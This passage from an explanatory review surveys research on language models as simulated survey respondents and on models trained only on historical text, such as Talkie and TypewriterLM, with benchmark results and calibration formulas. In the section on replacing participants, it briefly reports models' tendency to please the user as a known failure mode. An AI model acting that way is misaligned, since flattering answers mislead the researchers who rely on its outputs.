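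The effect depends on the question, and the outsider's view did not appear when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive. The identity in the prompt made little difference there. The comparison also shows only which of the two sets of human answers a model's answers were closer to, not how far they were from either. Replacing the label "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought the answers closer to those of Black participants, presumably because people's writing appears beside their names more often than beside demographic labels.

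### Invented stereotypes

If models only repeated existing opinions about groups, they should predict few differences between groups on something nobody has discussed. Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026) tested this in *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, using four inkblots and eight abstract artworks. Some participants listed objects, ideas and a feeling that an image brought to mind. Others predicted what two contrasting groups, such as Republicans and Democrats or introverts and extroverts, would list. GPT-4o mini and a small Llama model did both tasks, answering the first as a member of a group.

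The researchers then had language models guess which of the two groups each list belonged to. Random guessing would be right half the time. The ranges cover five pairs of groups and two guessing models.

| Correct guesses | People | GPT-4o mini | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own associations | 46–60% | 51–83% | 56–84% |
| Associations predicted for a group | 57–79% | 71–100% | 72–97% |

People's own associations revealed almost nothing about their group. When people predicted others' associations, they exaggerated the differences between groups. The models exaggerated them much more, and Zhao and colleagues found that the content of the models' stereotypes matched neither people's associations nor the models' own earlier answers.

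Two features of the experiment may have inflated the contrast. The instructions for the prediction task falsely said that research had found differences between the groups, which invited stereotypes from both people and models. The guessing was also done by language models, which may have recognised stereotypes typical of language models more easily than real differences between people. Both tested models are also small and dated.

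Anthis and colleagues suggest asking a model to predict a person's answer as an expert would, instead of playing the person, because this may reduce the model's tendency to please. In the inkblot study, prompts to predict a group's answers produced the strongest stereotypes. Chuyao Wang found no detectable difference between prediction and role-play prompts, but only one of his models gave usable data for that comparison.

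### Western answers and country stereotypes

Without a description to follow, language models tend to answer like people in Western countries. *Which Humans?* (2023) compared model responses with large cross-cultural datasets and found that the responses most resembled those of people in WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) societies. The resemblance declined with cultural distance from those societies. The correlation was −0.70, so cultural distance accounts for about half of the variation in resemblance.

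Naming a country in the prompt helps, but Chuyao Wang's European study suggests that the model then relies on a general idea of the country. The study correlated the simulated country averages for each question with the real ones. The median correlation was −0.03 when the prompt gave only age, birth year and sex. It was 0.52 when the prompt also named the country, and the same when it gave the country alone. With all 20 facts about each person it was 0.44, so the additional detail did not help and may have done harm.

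Simply averaging the real survey results of neighbouring countries worked better than using the model. The correlation was only slightly higher, at 0.55, but the typical error was less than a third as large (0.056 against 0.180 on a scale from 0 to 1). The model put countries in roughly the right order but gave poor estimates of how high or low their answers were. One would expect the same pattern from national stereotypes, although Wang points out that the data cannot distinguish stereotypes from knowledge of real surveys.

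On 11 of the 42 questions, the models ranked European countries backwards. The worst case was whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, with a correlation of −0.82. Most of these questions used scales on which a higher number meant less of what the question asked about. Human respondents saw a card with labels, but the models were given only a range of numbers and apparently treated higher numbers as meaning more. When Wang named the two ends of the scale in words in a follow-up experiment, the reversal largely disappeared. The original scores had low construct validity, since they measured how the models interpreted the scale as well as what they had learned about each country.

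Wang's models had only 7 and 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may contain more information about individual countries. The problem with unlabelled scales is easy to fix whatever the model's size.

### Answers that are too accurate

In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans and Replicate Human Subject Studies* (2022), Aher, Arriaga and Kalai ran four classic experiments on simulated participants who differed only in surname and title. The largest models reproduced the main findings of three of the four, including a new scenario modelled on Milgram's obedience study.

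The fourth experiment tested the *wisdom of crowds*, the finding that individual guesses about a quantity can be far off while their average is close. The more advanced models failed to reproduce this because most of their simulated participants gave exactly the right answer to obscure questions, such as the melting point of aluminium (660°C). Answers like these have no errors to average out, so they can't be used to study the effect.

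Aher and colleagues did not see this distortion in earlier GPT models and suspect that training for truthfulness caused it. They also asked GPT-4 for a story about a five-year-old wondering how long it would take to drive to the moon. In the story, the child divides 238,900 miles by 60 miles an hour, gets 3,982 hours and converts this to 166 days.

The digital twins built with GPT-4.1 also showed knowledge that their human counterparts lacked, so the problem is not limited to the older models that Aher and colleagues tested. It matters most in studies of what people don't know or get wrong, such as whether voters know what a policy costs or whether patients understand a risk. A confusing leaflet would seem clear if it were tested on simulated respondents who already knew the right answer.

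### Arguments for and against replacing participants

Anthis and colleagues regard such failures as solvable engineering problems. They list five: too little diversity, bias in the portrayal of particular groups, a tendency to please the user, humanlike answers produced by processes unlike human thought, and poor performance in unfamiliar settings. Their proposed remedies include adding realistic variation to prompts, drawing on a participant's existing emails or posts, and asking the model for a group's distribution of answers instead of one person's answer.

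They also warn against treating every stereotype as an error. A simulation in which men ran 90% of the largest American companies would have been accurate in 2024, but one in which most American pharmacists were men would not, because 60% were women.

The method has worked best for estimating average effects in experiments, where errors about individuals can cancel out. Hullman and colleagues report correlations between simulated and real effect sizes of roughly 0.5 in one large collection of studies and 0.85 in another, although the models exaggerated the effects in both. The models did worse on the subjects where demographic descriptions should matter most. In one collection, they reproduced 77% of main effects overall but only 42% in studies of socially sensitive topics such as race and gender.

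*Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* argues that some of the obstacles are conceptual, so better engineering will not remove them. The six fallacies are:

- equating the prediction of words with human intelligence;
- treating a language model as an average human;
- taking a match between a model's answers and people's as an explanation of people;
- attributing human qualities to the model;
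- treating an identity as something that fixes how its holders think;
- using a model's output in place of evidence from humans.

Some of these fallacies are stronger objections to silicon samples than others. A pollster who wants to know how many people support a tax only needs the model to give the right percentage, not to be intelligent or explain anyone's opinion. The fallacies about the average human and about identity correspond to errors that researchers have measured, such as the WEIRD lean and the outsider's view, which a better model might reduce.

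The last fallacy is harder to avoid by improving the model. Even a very accurate silicon sample is a prediction about people, and researchers have to compare it with human data to know that it is accurate. *Six Fallacies* itself accepts models as tools for role-play and quick tests of hypotheses if researchers validate the output against human data. Anthis and colleagues recommend them for pilot studies, so in practice the two sides are fairly close. The remaining question is how much human data a researcher needs and what to do with it.

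### Heuristic validation and statistical calibration

Researchers usually test a model where human answers exist and then rely on it elsewhere, a practice Hullman and colleagues call *heuristic validation*. It can fail even if the model is accurate on average. Suppose the model overestimates Republicans' donations to a charity by $5 and underestimates Democrats' by $5. If the parties are equally large, its estimate of the average donation is right, but its estimate of the difference between the parties is off by $10.

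Estimates based on a model's answers can still be biased when most of the individual answers are accurate. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a model classified 90% of cases correctly, yet a regression using its classifications had a bias of about 30%. The regression's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time, rather than 95%.

*Statistical calibration*, which uses people's answers to correct the model's, requires a human sample, the model's answers for those same people, and the model's answers for a much larger set of descriptions from the same population. The estimated average is

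estimate = human mean − λ × (model's mean on the human sample − model's mean on the large simulated sample)

where λ determines how much the model's answers count. If λ is 0, the estimate is simply the human mean.

Suppose 200 people rate a policy at 3.2 out of 5 on average. The model predicts 3.6 for the same 200 people and 3.7 for 10,000 simulated ones. With λ = 0.49, the estimate is

3.2 − 0.49 × (3.6 − 3.7) = 3.25

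The model rates the policy 0.4 too high for the people in the sample, but this error cancels out because it affects both of the model's means and the estimate uses only the difference between them. That difference suggests that the 200 people happened to be slightly less favourable than the population, so the estimate moves up a little.

The gain in precision depends on ρ, the correlation between the model's answers and people's answers to the question. If both vary equally, the variance of the estimate, as a multiple of the variance of the human mean alone, is

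1 − 2λρ + λ²(1 + *n*/*N*)

where *n* is the number of people and *N* the number of simulated answers. Here *n*/*N* is 0.02. With ρ = 0.5, the best λ is 0.5 / 1.02, or 0.49, and the variance falls to 0.755 of its original value. This is the precision that a survey of 200 / 0.755, or about 265, people would have had.

If the researcher trusts the model fully and sets λ to 1, the multiple is 1 − 1 + 1.02 = 1.02. The 200 people are then worth about 196, so 10,000 extra answers have made the estimate slightly worse. A well-chosen λ avoids this, and it also compensates for answers with too little spread, because a larger λ stretches them. It cannot compensate for a low correlation:

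| Correlation with people's answers | 200 people are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | 200 |
| 0.2 | 208 |
| 0.5 | 265 |
| 0.8 | 537 |

The correlation in the first row is close to what Chuyao Wang's models achieved within countries, and the one in the second row matches the average for the digital twins in nineteen new studies. Generating more answers hardly helps. At a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number would make the survey of 200 people only as precise as a survey of 267.

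Gains in practice have been modest. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that added 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas, which made the human sample equivalent to at most 11,275 human decisions. By the formula above, this implies a correlation of about 0.35. Another project, with 100 human responses from each of two large surveys, gained up to 14%. In the blog post *Validating language models as study participants*, Hullman attributes this partly to people's answers varying too much for any model to predict well.

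If the 200 people are psychology students, the calibrated result describes psychology students, however varied the 10,000 backstories are. The formula also requires a mean from human respondents, so it cannot be used to study people whom nobody can recruit, such as the dead.

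## Language models trained only on historical text

People from past societies cannot be surveyed, but some of them left a great deal of writing. Varnum, Baumard and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models based on historical text could offer informative tools for behavioral science*, proposed training language models on such writing and questioning the models in place of past populations. They hoped the models would reproduce the "collective mentality of the historical people whose writings were used to build them". A *historical language model* is pretrained only on text from before a chosen year.

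The cutoff is meant to keep out hindsight. A modern model's training text covers the First World War, so if the model predicts a war from 1913 newspapers, it may only be repeating what later books reported. *Leakage* occurs when later knowledge or attitudes enter a model that is supposed to represent an earlier time.

Surviving archives over-represent educated people, but supporters of historical models can argue that an elite sample is still useful. Psychologists have learned much from studying university students, and a change in educated people's views on divorce would be a real historical finding regardless of what farm labourers thought.

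This answer works for claims about the people who wrote. It works less well for comparisons between periods, because different groups wrote in different periods. Suppose that 70% of women and 30% of men favoured some reform in both 1850 and 1900, and that women wrote 10% of the surviving text from 1850 and 30% of the text from 1900. The share of text in favour would then be

1850: 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 30% = 34%

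1900: 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 30% = 42%

Models of the two periods would show opinion moving by eight points, although the views of men and women had not changed at all.

### Prompting a modern model to write from 1914

Telling a modern model to answer as someone from the past would cost much less than training one only on historical text. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens tested this approach in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), using passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a paragraph and its date and told it to continue in the same style. They then used a separate program they had trained to date prose to estimate a publication date for each continuation.

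The estimated dates peaked in the early twentieth century for authentic passages and in the twenty-first for GPT-4o's continuations. Underwood and colleagues measured the gap between the two sets of dates with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets. The divergence was 0.310 with one example of period prose in the prompt and 0.350 with twenty, so more examples did not help. It was 0.006 for GPT-1914, a small model they had pretrained only on books from 1880 to 1914, although that model's text was less coherent.

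Fine-tuning worked much better than prompting. After further training on about 2,000 passages from the period, the smaller GPT-4o mini scored 0.002. But this score only shows that the model could match the period's style as judged by a program that dates text. For a harder test, Underwood and colleagues chose 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently, such as beri-beri, a vitamin deficiency that writers of the time often blamed on a fungus. Experts saw four answers to the same question and tried to pick the authentic one. They chose the authentic answer 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time, and the answers of two unmodified models 10% and 4% of the time.

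Depending on the model, up to 20% of the prompted answers contained a disclaimer, such as a remark that some fact was not yet known in 1914, which a writer at the time could not have made.

Newer models imitate period style much better than GPT-4o, but a prompt doesn't remove what a model has learned. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date did not work reliably, especially when the later knowledge was only indirectly related to the question. Such knowledge can affect an answer without appearing in it, so a reader would have trouble noticing its influence.

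### Building Talkie and TypewriterLM

Several groups have therefore pretrained historical models from scratch. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe Talkie-1930, the largest such model they knew of when they released it in April 2026. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe a smaller one, TypewriterLM. The table gives the amount of text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words.

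| | Talkie-1930 | TypewriterLM |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (adjustable internal numbers) | 13 billion | 7.24 billion |
| Training text | 260 billion tokens | 54 billion tokens, used about 2.6 times |
| Period | up to the end of 1930 | 1700 to 1913 |
| Main sources | books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law | books from Harvard's library (97.7%) |

Copyright law and library collections largely determined these sources. Levine and colleagues stopped at the end of 1930 because later works were still under copyright in the United States. They used almost entirely English text because they needed to check the documents themselves. TypewriterLM mostly reflects what one university library acquired and kept. The proceedings of the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, record the speech of many people who never published anything, but they make up only 0.07% of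 the text. Reweighting could give these records more influence, but they would still represent only people who appeared in a criminal court.

All of this text comes from paper, so software has to convert images of the pages into text. Old print and damaged pages cause many errors, which slow down learning. Levine and colleagues estimate that, for the same amount of computing, a model trained on the output of conventional text-recognition software achieves only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raises this to about 70%. Newer software that uses a language model to read the page makes fewer errors but sometimes inserts modern facts. The Talkie team is therefore developing its own text-recognition system for historical documents.

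Modern material also gets into the training data when a library has recorded the wrong date for a book or an old novel has a recent introduction. Levine and colleagues used a program to filter out documents with anachronistic sequences of words, but some modern material got through. Talkie can describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, and even give some details about the United Nations and the division of Germany.

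Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, catalogue numbers, web addresses and editors' credits from their text. This cleaning is necessary because models can reproduce such material, as an earlier model trained on nineteenth-century London texts did when it generated the phrase "Digitized by Google". Luo and colleagues concede that removing all leakage remains difficult, but they released their datasets, so other researchers can look for what they missed. The Talkie team did not release its training text at launch, although Willison (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, hoped that it would later.

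### Teaching a historical model to converse

The usual post-training relies on examples and ratings from living people or other language models, which would bring modern manners and opinions back in.

Levine and colleagues first turned old books with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, into questions and answers. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 model from Anthropic, judge Talkie's replies, and trained Talkie to produce the kind Claude preferred. During this training, Claude's average rating of how well Talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained Talkie on selected conversations between it and another Claude model.

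They acknowledge that this process makes Talkie less true to its period. It left an earlier version answering in modern-looking lists. A change in what Talkie treats as a polite or reasonable opinion would be much harder to notice than lists, and would matter more to a researcher studying values.

Luo and colleagues restricted the vocabulary of TypewriterLM's example answers. They built each answer from a historical passage and accepted it only if every word belonged to

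*V*(*p*) ∪ *A*

where *V*(*p*) is the set of words in the passage *p* and *A* is a short list of grammatical words such as "the" and "thou". Numbers also had to appear in the passage. An answer about a steam engine could not call it "efficient", for example, unless the passage did.

The rule controls the wording of the answers but not the choice of questions. Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 answers, and people checked them. Luo and colleagues used these question-and-answer pairs to train a version of TypewriterLM that generated questions for a collection of 287,860 pairs. A modern model also judged which pairs were good enough to keep. Modern ideas of a sensible question or a useful answer therefore still have some influence, though probably much less than in Talkie.

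### Measuring surprise at later events

One test of a cutoff is whether later events surprise the model. The researcher takes a short description of an event and calculates the probability *p* that the model assigns to the text:

surprise = −ln *p* / (ln 2 × length in bytes)

One byte is roughly one character of English. If −ln *p* is 83 for a description of 100 bytes, the surprise is 83 / (100 × ln 2), or 1.2 bits per byte. Dividing by the length keeps long descriptions from seeming more surprising just because they have more words.

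Levine and colleagues applied this to nearly 5,000 events from a *New York Times* feature. Talkie's surprise rose for events after 1930, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues tested several historical models on events from Wikipedia's timelines and found a similar rise after each model's cutoff. A modern Llama model's surprise stayed fairly flat.

These results suggest that the cutoffs work on the whole, but they don't rule out individual leaks, since Talkie shows the expected rise even though it can identify Roosevelt. Some of the rise may also come from new vocabulary. A description that mentions a satellite or a computer would contain unlikely words even for a model trained on leaked text about the event.

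Excluding later text also makes a model less capable. Levine and colleagues trained a second model with the same design and amount of computing as Talkie, but on modern web pages, and it did better on standard tests. Leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 removed only about half of the gap. They suspect that text-recognition errors and the subjects the old text covers explain some of the rest.

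### Chronologic

A historical model also has to represent differences within its own period. People in 1876 disagreed with one another about as much as people do now, so a model that gives a single "Victorian view" of a subject is wrong. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can write from a particular position in the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930, using 866 questions drawn from 187 texts, including diaries, trial records, textbooks and novels. The researchers avoided well-known authors, whose work modern models might have memorised, and looked for less common perspectives, such as those of women, a formerly enslaved man, and authors whose books were published in Bombay and Tokyo.

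Each question comes with a description of its context. One asks how important Thomas Macaulay, a British official, was to Western education in India. The correct answer is the one the Indian nationalist Baman Das Basu would have given in 1922. Basu wrote that Indians had taken the lead themselves and had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay's memorandum. A British commission of 1882 credited Macaulay's advocacy, and the test uses its statement as a wrong answer. Both are authentic period opinions, so a model can't choose between them just by knowing the century.

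Other questions require the model to fill in a missing passage, write dialogue for a character, solve a textbook problem or recognise that nobody at the time could have known the answer. Underwood and colleagues scored the models in two ways. *Likelihood scoring* measures whether a model assigns a higher probability to the authentic answer than to several wrong ones. In *free generation*, the model writes its own answer and another program judges it.

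The table shows how often three models gave the authentic answer the highest probability.

| Likelihood scoring | Missing passages | Writing in context | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, pretrained only | 39.5% | 24.9% | 44.0% |
| Talkie's web-trained twin | 18.2% | 13.6% | 34.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.8% | 8.8% | 38.0% |

Talkie scored highest in every column. The most informative comparison is with its twin, which has the same design and used the same amount of computing. Historical training text roughly doubled the score on missing passages and nearly doubled it on writing in context. Even so, Talkie gave a wrong answer the highest probability more often than not, and Underwood and colleagues do not consider any of the tested models reliable enough yet for research that depends on these probabilities.

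Free generation gave a very different result. The last column shows how much later the answers sounded, on average, than the date in the question.

| Free generation (0–100) | Missing passages | Writing in context | Knowledge and inference | Years too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, tuned for conversation | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 12.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.1 | 20.2 | 50.2 | 84.2 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 79.1 |
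| GPT-5.6 (2026) | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 6.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 4.0 |

Prompting has improved since the experiments with GPT-4o. A modern model that is simply told the context now writes prose closer to the right date than Talkie does. Talkie's prose sounds later than it should, probably because more of its training text comes from the end of the period, when publishers produced more books.

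### How a written answer gets its score

Many answers to a question about the past can be plausible, so Underwood and colleagues could not just mark the harder ones right or wrong. They had Claude Sonnet 5 compare pairs of answers and choose the one that fitted the context better. A statistical model then gave each answer a strength θ, such that answer A beats answer B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

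They converted strengths into scores with a similar curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *b*Δ))

where Δ is the answer's strength minus the average strength of the authentic answers to the same question. They set *a* at about 2.20, which gives an average authentic answer (Δ = 0) a score of 0.90.

One question is about a US Army engineer who discussed in 1861 whether new rifled guns would replace smooth-bore ones. GPT-4o wrote that both would be useful "until rifled technology matures further". An engineer in 1861 did not know that rifled guns would replace the others, though the answer sounds reasonable now. The answer's strength was −1.65 and the two authentic passages averaged 2.87, so Δ was −4.52. The answer scored 0.16, which implies that *b* is about 0.86.

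The score of 0.90 for authentic answers was chosen to put these questions on a similar scale to the rest. Without that scaling, authentic answers would have scored between 0.33 and 0.65. GPT-5.6's 71.7 therefore shows that the model falls short of the authentic 90, but the size of the gap has no natural unit.

Differences between models' scores are easier to interpret. Six people judged pairs of answers, and the researchers estimated from their choices that each 10-point gap between two models makes a reader 5 percentage points more likely to prefer the higher-scoring model's answer, starting from 50%. By this estimate, a reader would prefer GPT-5.6's answer to Talkie's about 69% of the time, since the two are 38.8 points apart. The readers agreed with one another in only two-thirds of cases, so judging these answers is hard for people too.

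### Why the two scores disagree

The two tables rank slightly different sets of models, because likelihood scoring requires access to a model's probabilities and so could not be used on OpenAI's models. Qwen 2.5 72B appears in both tables. Talkie scored far above it on missing passages when Underwood and colleagues measured probabilities, but well below it when the models had to write the passages.

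Likelihood scoring depends heavily on style. A medical textbook from 1888 explains blood flow with the words "the real cause of the flow is the ventricular stroke". A modern model would more likely call the heart's contraction the "primary driver", a phrase that was rare before 1960. A long authentic answer contains many such period word choices, each a little improbable under a model trained on modern text, so the model may assign a higher probability to a wrong answer in modern prose. Talkie's training text makes period wording probable without any instruction.

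Free generation depends on following instructions. To fill in a missing clause, the model has to identify which clause is missing, what the surrounding argument requires and what form the answer should take. Talkie's light tuning did not train it to do this well. GPT-5.6 can work through the context step by step before answering, and it only has to find one answer that fits.

Most research on past attitudes needs more than a single plausible answer. A researcher comparing how acceptable an opinion was in 1850 and in 1900 needs to know how probable it was in each period relative to its alternatives. GPT-5.6 might write a convincing letter from an opponent of divorce and another from a supporter, but neither letter would show how common its view was. Likelihood scoring is closer to what such a study needs, though the models that do it best are still too inaccurate.

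### Caricatures of the past

Underwood and colleagues found that even the best modern models exaggerate the differences between past and present. When the models write dialogue for nineteenth-century novels, characters say "thee" and "thou" where novelists of the time would not have, and women become exaggeratedly pious. This resembles the outsider's view in silicon samples, since later writing about the Victorians dwells on what now seems strange about them.

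The models use the context they receive. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 descriptions from other questions, its score for writing in context fell from 68.0 to 54.3. That is still higher than the score of GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, with the correct descriptions, so much of a good score comes from general competence rather than from taking up a specific position.

Caricature may be fixable. When shown its own weak answers beside authentic ones, a reasoning model picked the authentic answer 71% to 84% of the time, so it could in principle filter out its own caricatures. Scores for writing in context have also risen in two years, from 26.0 for GPT-4o to 71.7 for GPT-5.6.

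### From a sentence to a population

Suppose a historical model, asked about marriage in 1900, generates the sentence "A wife's first duty is to her home". Thierry Poibeau's *What do historical language models model?* (2026) distinguishes textual, discursive and population-level claims. The generated sentence would be evidence of something different for each kind of claim.

A textual claim is about the documents. Here it would be that sentences like this one were probable in the kind of writing the model learned from. Researchers can check this by testing whether the model also assigns high probabilities to authentic passages kept out of its training text.

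A discursive claim is about how people publicly discussed a subject. For example, a researcher might claim that writers in 1900 could present a wife's domestic duty as common sense, without having to defend it. To support this, the researcher has to know who wrote such sentences, for whom, and in response to what. An author who insists on a wife's duty may be arguing against wives who had begun to neglect it. Underwood and colleagues suggest choosing a piece of advice from a 1910 conduct book and measuring how the probability a model assigns to it changes with the date, country and genre in the prompt. If the advice were common in conduct books but rare in fiction, it might describe an official ideal rather than ordinary manners.

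However well the model predicts text, it can't establish a claim about the whole population, such as that most people in 1900 believed a wife's first duty was to her home. If it gave that belief a probability of 80% against the alternatives, the figure would estimate the belief's share of writing, not of people, and reweighting can't add people who wrote nothing. Chronologic has the same limit, because its authentic answers also come from the written record. Underwood and colleagues say that testing a model of people picked at random from the streets of 1850 would require a different benchmark, which would be very hard to build.

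### Checks against dated surveys

Claims about whole populations are easier to check for recent decades, when pollsters asked representative samples the same questions more than once. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) uses two international survey programmes to compile 10,360 pairs of results from 72 countries between 1985 and 2022. Each pair shows how people in one country answered the same question in an earlier and a later year. The researchers gave six modern models the country, year and question and asked them to predict the percentage of people who chose each answer.

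They measured change by how far answers had to move along the scale. In Bangladesh, for instance, people rated army rule as follows:

| Army rule is | 1996 | 2018 | Cumulative, 1996 | Cumulative, 2018 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 1.0% | 13.1% | 1.0% | 13.1% | 12.1 |
| Fairly good | 5.8% | 25.9% | 6.8% | 39.0% | 32.2 |
| Fairly bad | 23.1% | 22.2% | 29.9% | 61.2% | 31.3 |
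| Very bad | 70.1% | 38.9% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The differences add up to 75.6 points. Dividing by three, the number of steps on the scale, gives 25.2%, or a distance of about 0.25. "Very bad" was the most common answer in both years, so a test based only on the most common answer would have shown no change.

The models' predictions mostly did not reflect changes in opinion over time. Where opinion had shifted noticeably between two years, both of a model's predictions were closer to the same year's real answers in 80% to 87% of pairs, and each prediction was closer to its own year's answers in only 9% to 15%. Naming a year in the prompt made predictions worse about as often as it made them better, although naming the earlier year helped on average where opinion had changed most. When the models did predict a change, they usually got the direction of large shifts right but underestimated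 their size.

GPT-5.4's prose in Chronologic sounded on average only about two years earlier than the target date, but in ChronoCulture the model had the same difficulty as the others in telling one year's opinions from another's. The tasks differ, so this isn't a strict comparison, but it suggests that convincing period style is poor evidence that a model knows what people of the period thought.

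Saha and colleagues did not test any historical models, and their test would not work for Talkie, whose training text ends 55 years before the first survey. Large-scale opinion polling in the United States only began in the mid-1930s. In the nearest available check, Yakura and colleagues compared Talkie's answers to eight questions with the earliest Gallup polls on similar subjects, which date from 1936 to 1969. Talkie's answers matched the majority view on five. Random guessing would match at least five about 36% of the time, so this is hardly any evidence that Talkie reflects public opinion. Some of the polls were also taken decades after its training text ends.

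A later cutoff would allow a better test. Luo and colleagues mention a family of historical models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Researchers could compare the 1946 version with polls from the preceding ten years and use its errors to judge how far to trust the 1913 version. That judgment would still depend on the archive having the same biases in both periods.

### Talking to a model from 1930

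Yakura and colleagues used Talkie to study living people instead. They wanted to know whether talking with a model trained only on historical text would weaken what the psychologists Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert call the *illusion of moral decline*. Mastroianni and Gilbert had found that people consistently think others used to be kinder and more honest, even though surveys over the decades show little change in how people rate the morality of their own time.

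They recruited 240 people in the United States and Britain and randomly assigned them to Talkie or to GPT-5.5, a modern model from OpenAI. Participants first rated, from 1 to 7, how much people value "being kind, honest, nice, and good" today and how much they valued it about 100 years ago. They then chatted with their model and tried to predict how it would complete four statements on moral subjects, such as a married woman taking a job when her husband can support her. They had up to three attempts at each statement, with feedback, and the best predictors won a bonus. Afterwards they repeated the ratings.

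Perceived decline is the rating for today minus the rating for the past, so a negative number means people seem to have become worse.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | −0.80 | 0.07 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.61 | −0.54 | 0.08 |

(The last row does not add up exactly because of rounding.) Perceived decline shrank by 0.79 points more among those who had talked to Talkie, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.44 to 1.15. Nearly all of the change came from lower ratings of people in the past. In the Talkie group, the average rating of people 100 years ago fell from 5.49 to 4.66, while the rating of people today hardly changed.

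This is evidence about the participants, not about people in 1930. Random assignment shows that talking to Talkie rather than GPT-5.5 changed what they believed. That would be true even if Talkie's picture of its time were completely inaccurate, and an actor with a good script might have had the same effect.

It is also unclear which feature of the conversation caused the effect. The participants knew their model came from 1930, and Talkie differs from GPT-5.5 in size, style and ability as well as in its cutoff. Talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* offers a web-trained twin of Talkie for such comparisons. Yakura and colleagues suggest using this twin, which would have been a closer control. They also measured the effect only minutes after the conversation, so it may not last.

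### Replacing one false picture with another

The participants ended up rating the past and the present about equally. This may not be a correction, since nobody surveyed people in the 1920s about their kindness and nobody knows whether 4.66 is more accurate than 5.49.

The choice of topics gave participants reasons to think worse of the past. The twelve statements in the pool covered disputed topics such as interracial marriage, contraception and the physical punishment of children, and Talkie and GPT-5.5 took opposite sides on ten of them. The researchers based some statements on survey questions on which opinion has changed greatly since the 1970s. Participants also asked Talkie mostly about women's rights, race and homosexuality. But the ratings were about kindness and honesty. Someone can hold a bigoted view of marriage and still be honest with customers and kind to neighbours, so participants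 may have inferred everyday behaviour from opinions on other topics.

Talkie's output also seemed more uniform than it was, because Yakura and colleagues generated 25 completions of each statement but chose only one as the official answer for every participant to predict. The completions about euthanasia and physical punishment were divided, but participants were still scored against a single answer. The official answer on interracial marriage was that "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". Couples in such marriages would have disagreed, but they probably wrote very little of Talkie's training text.

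So a skewed archive could well replace a nostalgic picture of the past with an unfairly harsh one, but it could also make the past look better than it was. The people who published books and newspapers may have been more tolerant than their neighbours on some subjects and less tolerant on others, and there is no way to tell which from Talkie's text. Yakura and colleagues describe such a model as an extension of what people wrote and archives preserved, not as a record of what people in 1930 believed.

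A teacher who uses a historical model in class could reduce this risk by showing students several completions of the same sentence, including ones that disagree, alongside documents by people who were rarely published. In a further experiment, researchers could ask participants to estimate how many people in 1930 shared the view in a generated text. The answers would show whether participants had assumed that the text represented the whole population.

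## Fictional characters and stories as evidence of human values

Some researchers treat fiction as evidence of what people want and approve of, even though its characters are invented and have no opinions of their own. They do so because writers draw on what they know of people, and audiences have to find the result believable.

The psychologists Mar and Oatley argued in *The Function of Fiction is the Abstraction and Simulation of Social Experience* (2008) that a story simulates the social world much as a weather forecast simulates the atmosphere. A forecasting program keeps only the pressure, temperature and wind, which are useful for prediction, and a novelist similarly keeps only the parts of a character's day that matter to the character's goals. This simplification can help people understand another person's mind and work out what happens when several motives interact, both of which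 are difficult in real life. Most people can predict that a victim may want revenge, for example, but a story can show what might happen when the victim also loves the person who hurt them, which is harder to predict.

Novelists don't get the kind of correction a forecaster gets by finding out the next day whether the forecast was right. A book based on mistaken psychology can sell well if its readers make the same mistake. *Evaluating whether stories can promote social cognition* (Mar, 2018) lists three conditions for learning about people from stories: the stories contain accurate social content, readers learn this content, and they apply it in real life. A believable character is weak evidence that the first condition holds, just as the believable residents of Smallville were weak evidence about real towns.

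Selection also creates patterns that life does not have. Mar and Oatley remark that the weather in literature is never a coincidence, so a dark and stormy night signals trouble. Someone who learned about the weather only from novels might wrongly conclude that storms cause trouble between people.

In *Can We Fall in Love with AI Fiction?*, Elkins (2026) suggests that novels are especially useful for training language models because they show how a feeling leads to an action and how that action affects other people. Many other kinds of text report only the outcome. Novels also show people changing their minds. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Elizabeth Bennet reads a letter from Mr Darcy and realises that she has misjudged both him and his rival. A scientific paper, by contrast, usually presents a conclusion with the earlier mistakes removed. Elkins offers this as a hypothesis. She thinks such examples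 are rarer in other texts, not absent, and mentions ethnography and diplomatic letters as partial exceptions.

Even if novels contain this information, a model may have trouble using it. Elkins cites a 2024 test in which language models judged claims about whole novels. They were right 59.8% of the time when a single sentence could settle the claim, but only 41.6% of the time when they had to combine evidence from across the book. A character's change of mind often takes hundreds of pages, so a model would have to combine evidence in this way to follow it.

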